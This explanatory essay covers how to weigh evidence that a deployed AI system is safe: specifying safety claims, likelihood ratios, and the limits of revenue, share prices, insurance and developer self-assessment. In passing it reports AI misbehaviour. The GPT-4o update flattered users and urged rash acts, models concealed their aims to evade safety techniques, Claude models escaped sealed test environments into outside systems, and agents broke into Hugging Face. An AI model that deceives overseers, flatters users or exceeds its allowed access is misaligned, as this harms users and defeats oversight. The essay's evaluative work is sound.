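# Evidence that a deployed AI system is safe: commercial success, self-assessment and independent checks

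## What a claim of safety says, and what counts as evidence for it

A deployed AI system is an AI model in use by customers or inside a company, together with the instructions, tools, filters, permissions and monitoring around it. The model is a large neural network trained to produce text, code or actions in response to input. Evidence about whether such a system is safe can include its revenue and number of users, reports from the company that built it, the system's own statements about itself, outside tests, red-teaming (a deliberate search for failures by people or programs acting as adversaries), audits, and the record of incidents in use. Some of this evidence is highly relevant to safety, and some is barely relevant. Sorting it requires a claim specific enough that it could turn out to be false, and a way to measure how much an observation should change belief in that claim.

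### The four parts of a safety claim

Nobody can check the claim "this assistant is safe" because it doesn't specify which harm is meant or how much of it would be too much. A usable safety claim has four parts: a specific harm, a limit on its rate or severity, the system's use, and the conditions of that use. European law uses the same elements. The European Commission's *Article 3*, which contains the definitions for the EU's AI Act, defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, and includes the specific context and conditions of use in a system's intended purpose.

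Suppose a home insurer has an assistant that answers policyholders' questions. "The assistant is safe" might become a more specific claim: over the next three months, version 3 of the assistant, when answering questions about existing insurance claims, will disclose one customer's personal data to another in fewer than 1 in 100,000 conversations, provided that it can read claim files but not alter them and the insurer doesn't change the filters. Counting leaks could show that this safety claim is false. The wording also determines how much evidence the insurer needs. By the arithmetic in Bandana Kaur's *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (APIsec Research Labs, 2026), a system that leaked at exactly that rate would still have about a 5% chance of getting through 300,000 independent conversations without a leak. A trial of 1,000 conversations without a leak would therefore provide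 almost no evidence for the insurer's claim, though it would nearly rule out a leak rate of 1 in 100. The claim covers only leaks, so the insurer would need a separate one for other failures, such as wrong advice about a flooded kitchen.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, work through a fuller example. A fictional company, RobotCorp, makes robots that work beside people and wants a coding agent (an AI system that writes and submits software changes itself) built on Google's Gemini 2.5. The claim is that the probability of the agent causing unacceptable harm over the next three months is below 1 in 10,000. Unacceptable harm means a loss above $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty, counted over the lifetime of the products the agent helped build. The researchers divide that probability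 into 1 in 20,000 for harm involving human malice, 1 in 40,000 for the agent's honest mistakes, and 1 in 40,000 for "scheming", the covert pursuit of aims at odds with the company's.

The claim's precision is only partly justified. Barrett and Bloomfield's team list as an open problem that nobody derived the figure of 1 in 10,000, and RobotCorp has yet to gather the evidence for most of its controls. Still, the claim is precise enough for a reader to see exactly where the argument is weak, which would not be possible with a vaguer one.

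Barrett, Bloomfield, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, examined Google DeepMind's published argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming. They praised its clear structure, but found that DeepMind had not defined "severe harm". DeepMind also had not made clear whether "the AI model" included tools, memory and guardrails, or whether "internal deployment" meant one laboratory or the whole of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. Before they could begin, the reviewers had to set their own threshold for severe harm (losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident). A different threshold, such as $10 million in losses, would have changed the claim they were assessing.

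Some safety claims compare one system with another instead of giving absolute numbers. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives an example of each kind of claim. One is that a system is acceptably safe for summarising documents in approved business settings, and the other is that it is at least as safe as the previous version on relevant tests. The comparative claim is easier to support, and developers will often have nothing better. Its value depends on how well people understand the older version. If that version leaked data and nobody noticed, the new one can leak data too and still be as safe as the old one.

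### Model, system and company

In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which it described as "safe for general use". According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers with some safeguards lifted. When a Fable 5 user asks about certain topics, a less capable model answers instead. This happens in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. In Semafor's *Anthropic releases guardrailed version of Mythos for public use*, a company spokesperson said the two models differ in what their safeguards allow, not in what they can do.

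So Anthropic's phrase describes a system, the model plus its safeguards. A test showing that the bare model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities is evidence about both products, while a test in which hackers fail to get past Fable 5's filters is evidence only about Fable 5. Neither test measures how well Anthropic protects the model's weights (the stored numbers that make up the trained network) from theft, which is a matter of the company's security rather than the system's.

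*AI Safety* (2026) distinguishes model-level failures, which lie in how a model interprets and pursues a goal, from system-level failures, which lie in the software, permissions and oversight through which the model acts. Good conduct at one level does not guarantee it at the other. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out that strong controls can keep risk low even when a model has worrying tendencies, and that a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may still do harm when software chains together many of its actions over hours.

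They call the mistake of judging the whole by a part an "abstraction error", and they describe four ways to make it:

- An assessor examines the flagship product while the company runs other versions, including internal tools with broader permissions.
- The company changes a filter, adds a tool or reroutes some users to another model, and the assessor's finding now describes a configuration that nobody uses.
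- Each component passes its own test, and the harm comes from the way they work together.
- The public product is well defended and the storage of the weights is not. A thief who copies the weights can run the model with no filters at all.

From this they conclude that confident conclusions about risk are best drawn at the level of the company as a whole. That seems right for a regulator or an insurer of the developer. It is less obviously right for a firm that needs a system for one narrow job, since a well-run company can still sell a system unsuited to that job. Broad findings are also less precise, so a narrow finding is easier to trust, although it covers less. Anka Reuel, a doctoral researcher at Stanford who studies AI evaluation, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that each step from model to system to several interacting systems adds new sources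 of variation to the result.

### Who makes the claim, and for whom

The developer is the company that trains the model. Brundage and colleagues also count a company that significantly extends someone else's model, through further training or by adding major abilities such as tool use. The deployer is the firm that uses the system in its own business, like the insurer in the invented case. One company can be both. The EU's legal terms are similar but not identical. Under the AI Act, a firm that has another firm develop a system is a "provider" if it puts the system on the market or into service under its own name.

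Users, such as the policyholder or a claims clerk, work with the system directly. The neighbour whose injuries appear in a claim file is an affected third party. She does not use the assistant, never chose it and may not know that it exists, but a leak would harm her as much as any customer. The assessor evaluates the system or verifies what others claim about it, and may work for the developer, the deployer or neither.

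Who made a safety claim matters because the claim may not hold when another party relies on it. RobotCorp first tried to build on DeepMind's argument about scheming. Barrett and colleagues found that the argument relied on oversight inside Google, which RobotCorp does not get when it buys the model. The harm threshold was also too high for RobotCorp, because the reviewers had read "severe" as more than $1 billion, a hundred times RobotCorp's limit. Several objections to the original argument also remained unresolved. RobotCorp therefore had to build a case around its own controls. The researchers recommend that developers give customers the exact conditions of use under which a safety claim holds, as makers of railway and automotive components already do.

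### How far an observation should move belief

Once the claim is fixed, evidence for it is anything more probable if the claim is true than if it is false. The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(evidence if safe) / P(evidence if unsafe)

Here "safe" means that the stated claim holds. The odds are the probability of "safe" divided by the probability of "unsafe", so 80% confidence means odds of 4 to 1. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1 doesn't change the odds.

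The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose a buyer is 80% confident that a system is safe, which means odds of 4 to 1, and then learns that its revenue is growing fast. If safe systems have fast-growing revenue with probability 0.6 and unsafe ones with probability 0.5, this evidence multiplies the odds by 1.2, to 4.8 to 1, and confidence rises to about 83%. Suppose instead that the buyer learns the system passed a test that catches 80% of unsafe systems and wrongly fails 10% of safe ones. Safe systems pass with probability 0.9 and unsafe ones with probability 0.2, so a pass multiplies the original odds by 4.5, to 18 to 1, and confidence rises to about 95%.

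| What the buyer learns | Probability if safe | Probability if unsafe | Ratio | Confidence, from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue grows fast | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 83% |
| Revenue does not grow fast | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 76% |
| The system passes the test | 0.9 | 0.2 | 4.5 | 95% |
| The system fails the test | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.125 | 33% |

Fast growth is weak evidence that a system is safe because, in this example, unsafe systems sell nearly as well as safe ones. People who count growth as support often consider only how likely it is for a safe system and skip the column for unsafe ones. It would take more than eight independent observations this weak to equal one passed test. Revenue, user numbers and market value do not count as independent observations, because they tend to rise together. The ratios can be multiplied only if the observations are independent once we know whether the system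 is safe.

Tests can be weak in the same way. Kaur compares two imaginary red-team campaigns, each of which draws harmful output from an unsafe model 90% of the time. The first also succeeds against 10% of acceptable models, and the second against 85%. If the first campaign fails to break a model, the odds that the model is acceptable rise by a factor of 9. If the second fails in five independent attempts, the odds rise by a factor of about 7.5. Readers cannot tell the two campaigns apart if a report gives the attack success rate without the rate against acceptable models.

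The ratio also depends on which claim is in dispute. Kaur considers a model that gives no harmful answers to 520 test prompts. If the question is whether the harm rate is 1 in 100 or half that, the ratio is almost 14, which raises the buyer's confidence in the lower rate from 80% to 98%. If the question is whether the rate is 1 in 1,000 or half that, the same result has a ratio of only 1.3 and raises the buyer's confidence to 84%, about the same as the revenue figures did.

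All of this requires someone to estimate probabilities. For a test, an assessor can measure part of this by running the test on a reference model known to have the dangerous ability and counting how often the test detects it. That share is the test's detection power, and it can fall when a system recognises that it is being tested. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report the resulting rate. Other evidence is harder to quantify. The reviewers of DeepMind's argument asked whether each result was more likely if the claim was true than if it was false, but they gave their verdicts in words because they considered the probabilities too subjective, and the results too dependent on one another, to publish figures. They concluded that DeepMind's tests give moderate support to the claim that the model showed no expert-level stealth on those particular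 tasks, and only weak support to the claim that it lacks such stealth in real deployment.

### Questions to ask of any evidence

The strength of evidence depends partly on who produced it. A developer has to judge whether its product is too risky to release while also competing on speed and market position, which Brundage and colleagues treat as a structural conflict of interest. If the developer in the example runs the test up to five times, with independent results, and publishes only a pass, an unsafe system will pass at least once about two times in three. A buyer who reads about that pass should be 86% confident that the system is safe, down from 95%, even if everything in the published report is true.

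A record is evidence of safety only if an unsafe system would probably have produced a different one. If the insurer cannot detect leaks, its record will show none whether or not any occurred, so three months without a recorded leak should not change its managers' view of whether the system is safe.

A claim of safety needs to specify which version of a system and which use it covers. In the fictional RobotCorp example, after any change to the agent's model, surrounding software or permissions, the company must validate the agent again before it may merge code. Real systems change quickly. Fable 5 appeared in June 2026. By September Anthropic had replaced it with Fable 5.1 and loosened some restrictions so that false alarms would block fewer scientists and security researchers, according to BGR's *Claude Fable 5.1 Vs Claude Mythos 5.1*. A firm that bought the new version because of tests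 on the June filters would have to find out what the new filters let through.

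## Usage, revenue and market value as evidence

*Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that Anthropic had revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion in the same months of 2025. Revenue is a commercial metric, or measure of business success, as are the number of users, their ratings and the company's market value. The buyer in the earlier example gained only three percentage points of confidence from fast growth, because the example assumed that unsafe systems sell nearly as well as safe ones. A defender of commercial metrics would reject that assumption and argue that markets punish unsafe products, so a product that sells this well is probably safe.

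### The case for commercial metrics

The argument that commercial success is evidence of safety has four premises: buyers stop using unsafe products, legal claims and bad publicity cost companies money, investors and insurers charge for risk, and heavy use reveals faults.

A business that loses money through an AI system has a reason to stop using it. Anthropic charges mostly by use, according to MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Gap Up*, so a dissatisfied customer can cut its spending quickly. Even so, more than 11,900 customers spent at least $100,000 each over 12 months. Many firms that spend this much have lawyers and security staff who look for problems. If Anthropic's Claude models often damaged these businesses, the damage should show up in Anthropic's revenue.

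Legal claims give the developer its own reason to take care. Anthropic's listing documents disclose uncapped indemnities (promises to cover another party's losses) and a $1.5 billion copyright settlement that its insurance did not fully cover, as Sellers reported in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (2026). A company that expects more future income also has more to lose from a scandal. Anthropic has told investors that it could lose customers and revenue if its models are used harmfully, according to IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic*.

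Investors and insurers back their judgements with money and have no obvious reason to flatter the developer. A share price combines the views of thousands of people, some of whom make a living by finding bad news about a company before others do. An insurer that underestimates a risk bears the loss itself.

Users also put a system in situations that no tester thought of. The home insurer would need 300,000 conversations to check its claim about leaks. A trial that large would be expensive, but a popular product has that many conversations very quickly.

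These premises hold for some kinds of harm. A coding assistant that deleted its users' files every week would soon lose customers. If the premises held for every kind of harm, rising revenue would be strong evidence of safety. They fail for many kinds, so commercial metrics are generally weak evidence of safety.

### Harm that buyers miss or do not pay for

A buyer drops an AI system because of a harm only if the buyer notices the harm, connects it with the system, is affected enough by it to care, and has a better alternative. The home insurer's assistant can fail in ways that meet none of these conditions. Suppose it shows a policyholder the medical details of the neighbour in the claim file. The neighbour isn't a customer, and if the insurer's managers never learn of the leak, they will renew the contract for the assistant.

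Some faults make a product more attractive to the firm that pays for it. Suppose an insurer's AI assistant wrongly tells some customers with flooded kitchens that their policies don't cover the damage, and they never make a claim. The insurer pays out less, and unless someone checks the advice, the assistant appears to have saved money.

Commercial success is weak evidence that a system won't cause a rare disaster. A system with a 1 in 1,000 chance each month of causing a catastrophe has a 97.6% chance of getting through two years without one, and if it does, its customers have no bad experience to react to. A system with no such risk would certainly get through. Two years without a catastrophe therefore have a likelihood ratio of about 1.02, which would raise a buyer's confidence that the system has no such risk from 80% to 80.4%.

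Buyers can also like what harms them. In that case their satisfaction may even be a warning sign, as OpenAI learned from an update to ChatGPT.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

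OpenAI trains such a model partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, OpenAI scores them with a set of reward signals, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI had a sensible reason to add it, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

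The update also included changes to the use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It also believes the user ratings probably increased the shift toward sycophancy, because people sometimes favour agreeable answers. The company called this an early assessment and did not separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

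Before the launch OpenAI checked the new model in several ways:

| Check | What it covered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Maths, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mainly misuse by malicious users, plus questions on topics such as suicide and health | Did not stop the launch |
| A/B test, in which a small group of users tried the new model | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences, patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |
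| Conversations with expert testers | How the model behaved in practice | Some testers felt that it was slightly off |

None of OpenAI's tests before one release measured sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. The model's results were good, but some experienced testers had misgivings that they could not quantify. OpenAI launched the model because users in the trial had responded well, and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

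The release reached everyone on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B test measured whether people liked the answers. But OpenAI had just trained the model to earn that kind of approval, so approval could hardly show whether the training had gone too far. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a harmfully flattering model passes such a test 90% of the time and a more candid one 70% of the time. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of about 0.78 (70/90) in favor of safety, and a buyer who was 80% confident that the model was safe should drop to 76%.

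The episode also gives some support to the premise that heavy use exposes faults, since two days of full release revealed what the earlier checks had missed. But OpenAI was watching closely, and the model's flattery was conspicuous. A milder version might have lasted much longer. A user who is told that a rash decision is brave may give the response a thumbs-up immediately and regret the decision a month later, when there is no button to record that regret. OpenAI acknowledged that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus of its safety work.

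One episode cannot show how strongly people in general prefer flattery, and OpenAI gave no figures for the preference in its trial. Measuring it would take an experiment that randomly assigns people flattering or candid answers, then compares both their ratings and how their decisions turned out. OpenAI has the best access to these user ratings, yet it committed to treating problems such as deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a launch even when A/B tests look good.

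### Losses larger than the company

Liability encourages care only up to the amount that a company can lose. Because shareholders have limited liability, they can lose no more than the value of their shares. Anthropic's shares were worth about $1.63 trillion on 3 December 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*. If a company of that value ran a 1 in 10,000 risk of doing $10 trillion of damage, the expected harm would be $1 billion, but the shareholders' expected loss would be at most $163 million. A company that served only its shareholders would therefore refuse to pay $500 million for a safeguard that removed the risk, even though the safeguard would prevent $1 billion of expected harm.

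Harms far too small to threaten the company can also have little effect on its market value. A loss of $1 billion, the threshold Barrett and colleagues set for severe harm, is about 0.06% of Anthropic's market value on that December day, when the share price rose 9.3%. Even if the company paid for the whole loss, an investor could easily miss its effect on the share price.

Victims also have to know that an AI system was involved, prove that it caused their loss, and identify who is legally responsible, which might be the developer, the deployer or a criminal who misused the model. Some campaigners want courts to act before a disaster. Moran reports that a coalition of advocacy organisations has sued Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. If such suits succeeded, developers would bear more of the cost of the risks they create.

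### What share prices can reveal

Investors might still notice risks that customers and courts miss. In *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, Shen (2026) looked for one sign of this, a risk premium. This is the extra return that investors demand, on average, for holding shares that do badly when a misfortune hits many companies at once.

Shen took 387,051 *Wall Street Journal* articles published between 2016 and 2025 and kept the 7,787 that contained both a term for AI and a term for risk. A topic model, which groups words that tend to occur together, found 18 topics in them. Shen kept the 14 topics with enough articles that actually discussed harm from AI, then compared their vocabulary with the seven risk domains in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of risks drawn from existing frameworks. Four domains matched: privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and socioeconomic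 and environmental harm. For each, Shen built a daily measure of unexpected news, estimated how strongly each US share moved with that news, and checked whether the most sensitive shares earned different returns the following month.

Only the misinformation measure gave a reliable result. After adjustment for standard influences on returns, the most exposed shares earned 0.49 to 0.57 percentage points a month more than the least exposed. Without the adjustment, the gap was 0.43 points, which could be due to chance.

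Even this result has little to do with AI systems that give false answers. The misinformation measure comes from a single topic about elections, government policy, regulation and online platforms, and it peaked around events such as the passage of the EU's AI Act. Shen interprets it as tracking how clear AI policy is, and suggests that investors want compensation for owning shares in companies that suffer when policy is unclear.

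None of the 14 topics matched "AI system safety, failures, and limitations", the domain closest to the subject of a safety claim, so Shen had no measure of it to test. The newspaper did cover such failures, and one article in the sample reported that Microsoft had limited its Bing chatbot after unhinged responses. But the method matched whole topics, rather than single articles, to domains, and such stories fell into topics whose vocabulary was closer to other domains. The missing measure is therefore not evidence that investors don't care about system failures.

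Even if a genuine test found that investors earn no extra return for bearing the risk of AI system failures, that would not prove that share prices ignore the risk. Suppose two companies will each be worth $100 billion in a year if nothing goes wrong, but one has a 5% chance of an AI failure that would destroy $20 billion of its value. Its expected value is therefore $99 billion. Investors who want a 10% return will pay $90.9 billion for the safer company and $90 billion for the riskier one. The lower price fully reflects the risk, but both shares return 10% on average, so a study of average returns would find no difference between them.

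Investors may accept the same return from both because they can spread their money over hundreds of companies. One company's failure then costs them little, provided that failures don't all happen together. For this reason, Shen did not expect investors to demand a higher return for the risk of harm confined to single firms. To find out whether investors care about a particular company's safety, a researcher has to look at how its share price responds to news about that safety.

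*Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents* (Block, 2025) examines how share prices changed after companies reported cyber incidents. Since 2023, the US Securities and Exchange Commission has required listed companies to report incidents that a reasonable investor would consider important. Block collected 54 such reports from 36 companies and compared the closing share price on the day before each report with the price five trading days after it. Prices fell by 3.07% on average, which is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

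The average hides a large difference between companies worth less than $2 billion, which lost 7.49%, and larger ones, which gained 0.43%. An AI developer worth more than a trillion dollars is far more like the larger companies, for which Block found no sign of punishment.

Both numbers may be unreliable. Event studies usually subtract the price change explained by the wider market, but Block used the raw changes, so a week in which all shares fell would count as a reaction to the incident. Fifteen companies reported more than once, so the 54 cases are not fully independent. Block also seems to have classed companies by their value when the data were collected, so a company might count as small because its share price collapsed after an attack.

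If the 3% fall is accurate, it shows that investors respond to bad news once a company publishes it, but not that they can recognise an unsafe company beforehand. The fall also measures only shareholders' expected losses, which can be far smaller than the harm to the people whose data the attackers took.

### Anthropic's prospectus and listing

In the autumn of 2026, investors had to value Anthropic, which openly described its product as dangerous. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October before the company listed its shares, has 335 pages, of which 93 list risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

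Anthropic warned in its S-1 filing that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). It also disclosed that its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their aims, and that this might reduce its ability to measure how well they follow human intentions. Because the models write much of the company's code and do a growing part of its safety research, undetected misbehaviour could damage the work meant to catch it. According to CBS News, Anthropic added that new models could arrive too fast for it to evaluate them and put safeguards in place.

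A fairly safe developer would probably have printed much of the same text. A company that leaves a serious risk out of its prospectus invites shareholder lawsuits if the worst happens, so lawyers prefer long lists. Jay Ritter, who studies stock market listings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the company had even played down the danger to sound like a normal business. The specific admissions are stronger evidence than the general warnings, because a company that was confident in its measurements would have had less reason to tell investors that those measurements might get worse.

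Investors reportedly ordered six times as many shares as Anthropic offered, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Anthropic sold about 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion, and listed on Nasdaq on 19 November. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) gives its value at the offer price as about $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion including shares that employees and others have a right to receive. On that wider count, it was worth about $2 trillion at the first trade.

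Demand for an AI company's shares doesn't show that investors examined the danger and found it small. An investor can believe in a serious risk of human extinction and still buy, because extinction would make all other shares worthless too. Shares pay off only in futures where money still matters, so their prices contain very little information about other futures. For disasters short of extinction, limited liability and diversification weaken investors' incentive to examine the risk closely.

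Ordinary shareholders also have little power to act on their worries. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders control 50.1% of the votes, while the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors. Public shareholders can sell, but they cannot outvote the founders. This arrangement could protect safety spending from impatient investors, but it would equally protect the founders from investors who thought they were reckless.

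The share price then moved too much to be a measure of safety, since Claude's safety can hardly have changed as much in two weeks. CNA reports a high of $115.10 on the first day, a low of $73.85 on 25 November and a record of $122.18 on 3 December. The price fell 36% in six days, then rose 65% in the next eight.

Anthropic's shares rose about 16% on 30 November, to $106.45, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). MarketBeat's summary of the news around the rise includes a delay of at least six weeks to the initial training of Anthropic's next model, so that the company could strengthen security and alignment (the work of making a model pursue the aims its developers intend). MarketBeat classes the delay as neutral news, and also lists fast revenue growth, expected purchases by index funds, and a general recovery in AI shares.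 No one can tell from one day's price how much the delay contributed to the rise, or whether investors were rewarding caution.

OpenAI's valuation is even harder to interpret because the company was privately held in July 2026, when its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and had no public share price to show investors' first reaction. Its value in March, before the incident, was $852 billion, according to NPR's *AI giant Anthropic prepares to sell stock to the public*. Investors set a new value for a private company only when they buy shares in it, often months apart, so any later figure for OpenAI would also reflect everything else that had happened since March.

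Mowshowitz considered OpenAI's new model, Astra, impressive, and judged that Anthropic had struggled in the third quarter relative to OpenAI and others. The incident happened in the same quarter, so whatever business OpenAI lost because of it, the company still did well compared with a close rival. A higher valuation afterwards would show that investors expected larger profits, not that OpenAI had fixed the fault or that the fault had been minor.

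### Insurance as a signal

Insurers seem to be better judges of safety than shareholders, because they lose money when things go wrong and gain nothing when the customer's sales double. The price of a policy can also be used to infer the insurer's estimate of risk. Suppose the home insurer pays another company $20,000 a year for a policy that pays $1 million if its assistant causes a major data leak. If the seller expects at least to break even, it must believe the chance of a leak is no more than 2% a year. That would be useful evidence if the seller had examined the assistant and had records of past losses.

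National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes Anthropic as describing the market for AI insurance as "nascent and evolving" and saying that the company might fail to obtain some kinds of cover at a reasonable price or at all. Anthropic also warned that a catastrophic incident might exceed the capacity of any single insurer and possibly of the whole industry. Insurance premiums therefore leave out the same extreme losses as share prices do, because a premium can't show how likely a disaster is if no one sells cover for it.

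By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in ordinary commercial general liability policies across 49 US states, according to Bloomberg Law. The filings suggest that insurers are uneasy about the technology, or at least uncertain about what it will cost. They do not show which of two assistants is safer, because an exclusion for all generative AI applies to both.

Insurance policies written specifically for AI can provide more evidence about a single system. Bloomberg Law describes some that cover only a named model used for its declared purpose, much as a good safety claim specifies the version and the use. Others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer cannot explain, which could rule out most large neural networks. A firm that wants to treat its cover as evidence has to find out what the insurer tested, which losses the policy covers and how much it will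 pay. The policy may not cover the neighbour's distress at seeing her medical details in a stranger's hands.

### What commercial success does support

Repeated payment is good evidence that customers find a system useful. When thousands of firms each spend $100,000 or more a year and pay according to use, most probably get something they value. Their spending also supports one kind of safety claim, that the system does not often fail in obvious ways that hurt the paying customer. If an assistant gave absurd answers in one conversation out of ten, few firms would keep paying for it. The inference is strongest when the customers use the same version for the same job and could easily switch.

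Revenue and share sales are also evidence that a developer can, to some extent, pay for safety work and compensate people it harms. Anthropic held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026, before its listing, according to The Tech Portal. It had also committed to about $895 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within a year. These commitments could leave less money for safety work and compensation.

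A company that can afford safety work may not do it. On the day of the listing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems are safe, and said that the company's stronger finances strengthened its resolve, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports that a few weeks earlier the company had warned investors that extra safety testing could affect its competitive position. The six-week delay to its next model is better evidence of its priorities than the promise or its finances, because a careless company would be less likely to accept the commercial disadvantage of a delay, but it doesn't show that the extra work made the model safer.

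Poor sales aren't reliable evidence of danger either. When Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, Mowshowitz pointed to disappointing models, customers' concerns about how long the company keeps their data, and possibly the season. Only the concern about data bears on safety, and total revenue doesn't show how many customers shared it. A buyer would learn more by asking firms why they stopped using a system.

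## The developer's own assessment, and what makes an assessor independent

A buyer who wants to know how an AI system fails usually starts with what the developer has published. A system card accompanies a new model and describes the tests the developer ran and the safeguards it added. A risk report is broader, covering the dangers the developer sees in its models, its measures against them, and how much risk it thinks remains. A safety framework states in advance what the developer will do if its models become dangerous. All three are self-assessments, written by a developer that profits if the product sells.

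### What the developer knows

Developers know far more about their systems than anyone else. They can test unreleased versions, read training records and question the engineers. They also see faults early, when they are still easy to fix and have not harmed customers. When the evaluation nonprofit METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, much of the information it needed was not public. According to METR, Anthropic provided internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees.

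Self-assessment is most convincing when it hurts the company that publishes it. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports Anthropic's disclosure that Claude models had reached the internet from test environments that should have been sealed, and had then entered outside organisations' systems. A company has little reason to invent such a story. Suppose a developer would admit a serious fault 30% of the time if the fault were real and 1% of the time if it were not. The likelihood ratio is then 30 in favour of the fault being real.

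Reassurance from the same developer deserves less weight. Tom's Guide also reports OpenAI's finding that its agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the setup used in the public ChatGPT. That may well be true, and it matters to customers, but OpenAI chose which runs to compare and what to count as a compromise. If a developer would publish such a figure 90% of the time when the risk is low and 60% of the time when it is not, its publication favors low risk by a likelihood ratio of only 1.5.

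The developer makes similar choices throughout a system card. It picks the tests, so faults they don't cover will not appear in the card, as happened with sycophancy in GPT-4o. It sets the threshold for an acceptable result, sometimes after seeing the result. It also decides when to publish and how much to explain, and NPR found that system cards often give little detail about how the developer reached its results. Miles Brundage says in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (Kahn, 2026) that companies "kind of write their own rules". Brundage spent seven years at OpenAI before founding an institute that promotes outside audits.

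### Anthropic rewrites its safety policy

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary safety framework, in September 2023. It defined capability levels and the protections each would require. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put those protections in place before its models reached the next level. While that rule stood, and if Anthropic followed it, a buyer could infer from each new Claude model that the company believed either that the model was below the next level or that the protections were ready.

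Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the commitment to pause. Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued in the new policy that if one developer stopped while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Mint's *Guardrails off for Anthropic* reports that Anthropic also said governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and that safety had gained little traction at the federal level in the United States.

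The announcement came a day after the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had given Anthropic until that Friday to roll back safeguards or risk losing a $200 million contract. According to Mint, a source told CNN that the two events were unrelated.

Anthropic replaced the pause with a roadmap of safety goals and a series of risk reports. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes rules for external review of those reports and for selecting the reviewers. The company also separated its recommendations for the whole industry from what it plans to do alone.

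A buyer needs to know whether the protections around a particular model are good enough. The argument about competitors concerns whether the world is better off if Anthropic continues. That argument may be right, since a pause by one company could leave the total risk unchanged or make it worse. But Anthropic could be right to continue and still release a model with inadequate protections, which the old rule was supposed to prevent.

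People close to the policy disagree about whether Anthropic broke a promise. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a defence of the rewrite written in a personal capacity, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy. Anthropic had warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The author concedes that readers could easily have thought the company was binding itself. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replies that people relied on those promises, and that breaking them makes future agreements between laboratories and governments harder. He also thanks Anthropic for announcing the change openly instead of quietly ignoring the old rule.

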